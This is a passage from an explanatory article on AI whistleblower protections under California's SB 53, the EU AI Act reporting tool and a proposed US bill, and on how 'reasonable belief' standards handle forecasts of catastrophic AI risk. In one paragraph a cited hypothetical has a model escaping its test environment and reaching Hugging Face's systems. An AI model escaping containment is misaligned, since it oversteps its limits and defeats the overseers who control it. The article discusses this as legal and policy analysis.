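| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider the office oversees | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Open since November 2025 |
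| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Proposed |

SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal channel. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still cover him if he reported a crime.

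The EU's tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. This gives officials some of the advantage Solie had when he questioned Nosenko. At first the tool offered whistleblowers little protection beyond confidentiality. The directive's protection against retaliation covers all reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

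The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has supporters in both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues in May 2025. It defines security lapses to include weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which is what Aschenbrenner says his memo was about. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no progress since the Senate sent the bill to a committee.

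That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). If the protections don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

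### The limits of reasonable belief

Most of these rules require a reasonable belief rather than a good motive. The employee must believe what she reports, and a sensible person with the same information must be able to believe it too.

Setting motive aside works well when an investigator can check the warning. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who told a government body that a model might escape its test environment, before one did escape and reached Hugging Face's systems. They say it is unclear whether current law would protect her. Under Grassley's bill, she would not have to name a law that the company had broken, and officials could examine the test environment whether she was worried, ambitious or angry.

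A forecast of extinction fits these laws much less well. The EU directive covers future breaches only if they are "very likely". British law covers likely dangers to health and safety, but a tribunal in a 2004 case about legal duties took "likely" to mean more probable than not. On that reading, Hubinger's 10% chance that everyone will die would fall short, as would Alex Turner's one in three, while a 60% chance that one worker will get hurt could qualify.

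The American phrase "substantial and specific danger" is more flexible. In cases about government employees, federal judges have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A very severe danger could therefore count even if it is fairly unlikely, but judges have also refused to protect warnings they considered speculative.

Judges would also struggle to decide which forecasts are reasonable. AI researchers disagree so widely about extinction that an employee could find respectable experts to support almost any estimate of the risk. A lenient judge might protect nearly every sincere forecaster, which may be good for free speech but wouldn't help the public decide which forecast to believe.

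Authorities would also have trouble following up on predictions. Under the EU directive, they must normally tell a whistleblower within three months what they have done about a report. In that time the AI Office could find out whether a company had skipped a safety test, but not whether AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress for a new regulator that would evaluate advanced models. Its staff could check claims about what a model can do now, but they would still have to guess what its successors will be able to do.

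Coxon's thread was even further from what these laws cover. He wrote to the public, accused nobody of a specific breach and said he was revealing no secrets. The EU directive excludes information that is already fully public, and it protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. His later claim about poorly checked code would fit these rules much better, because a regulator could investigate it without asking why he had raised it.
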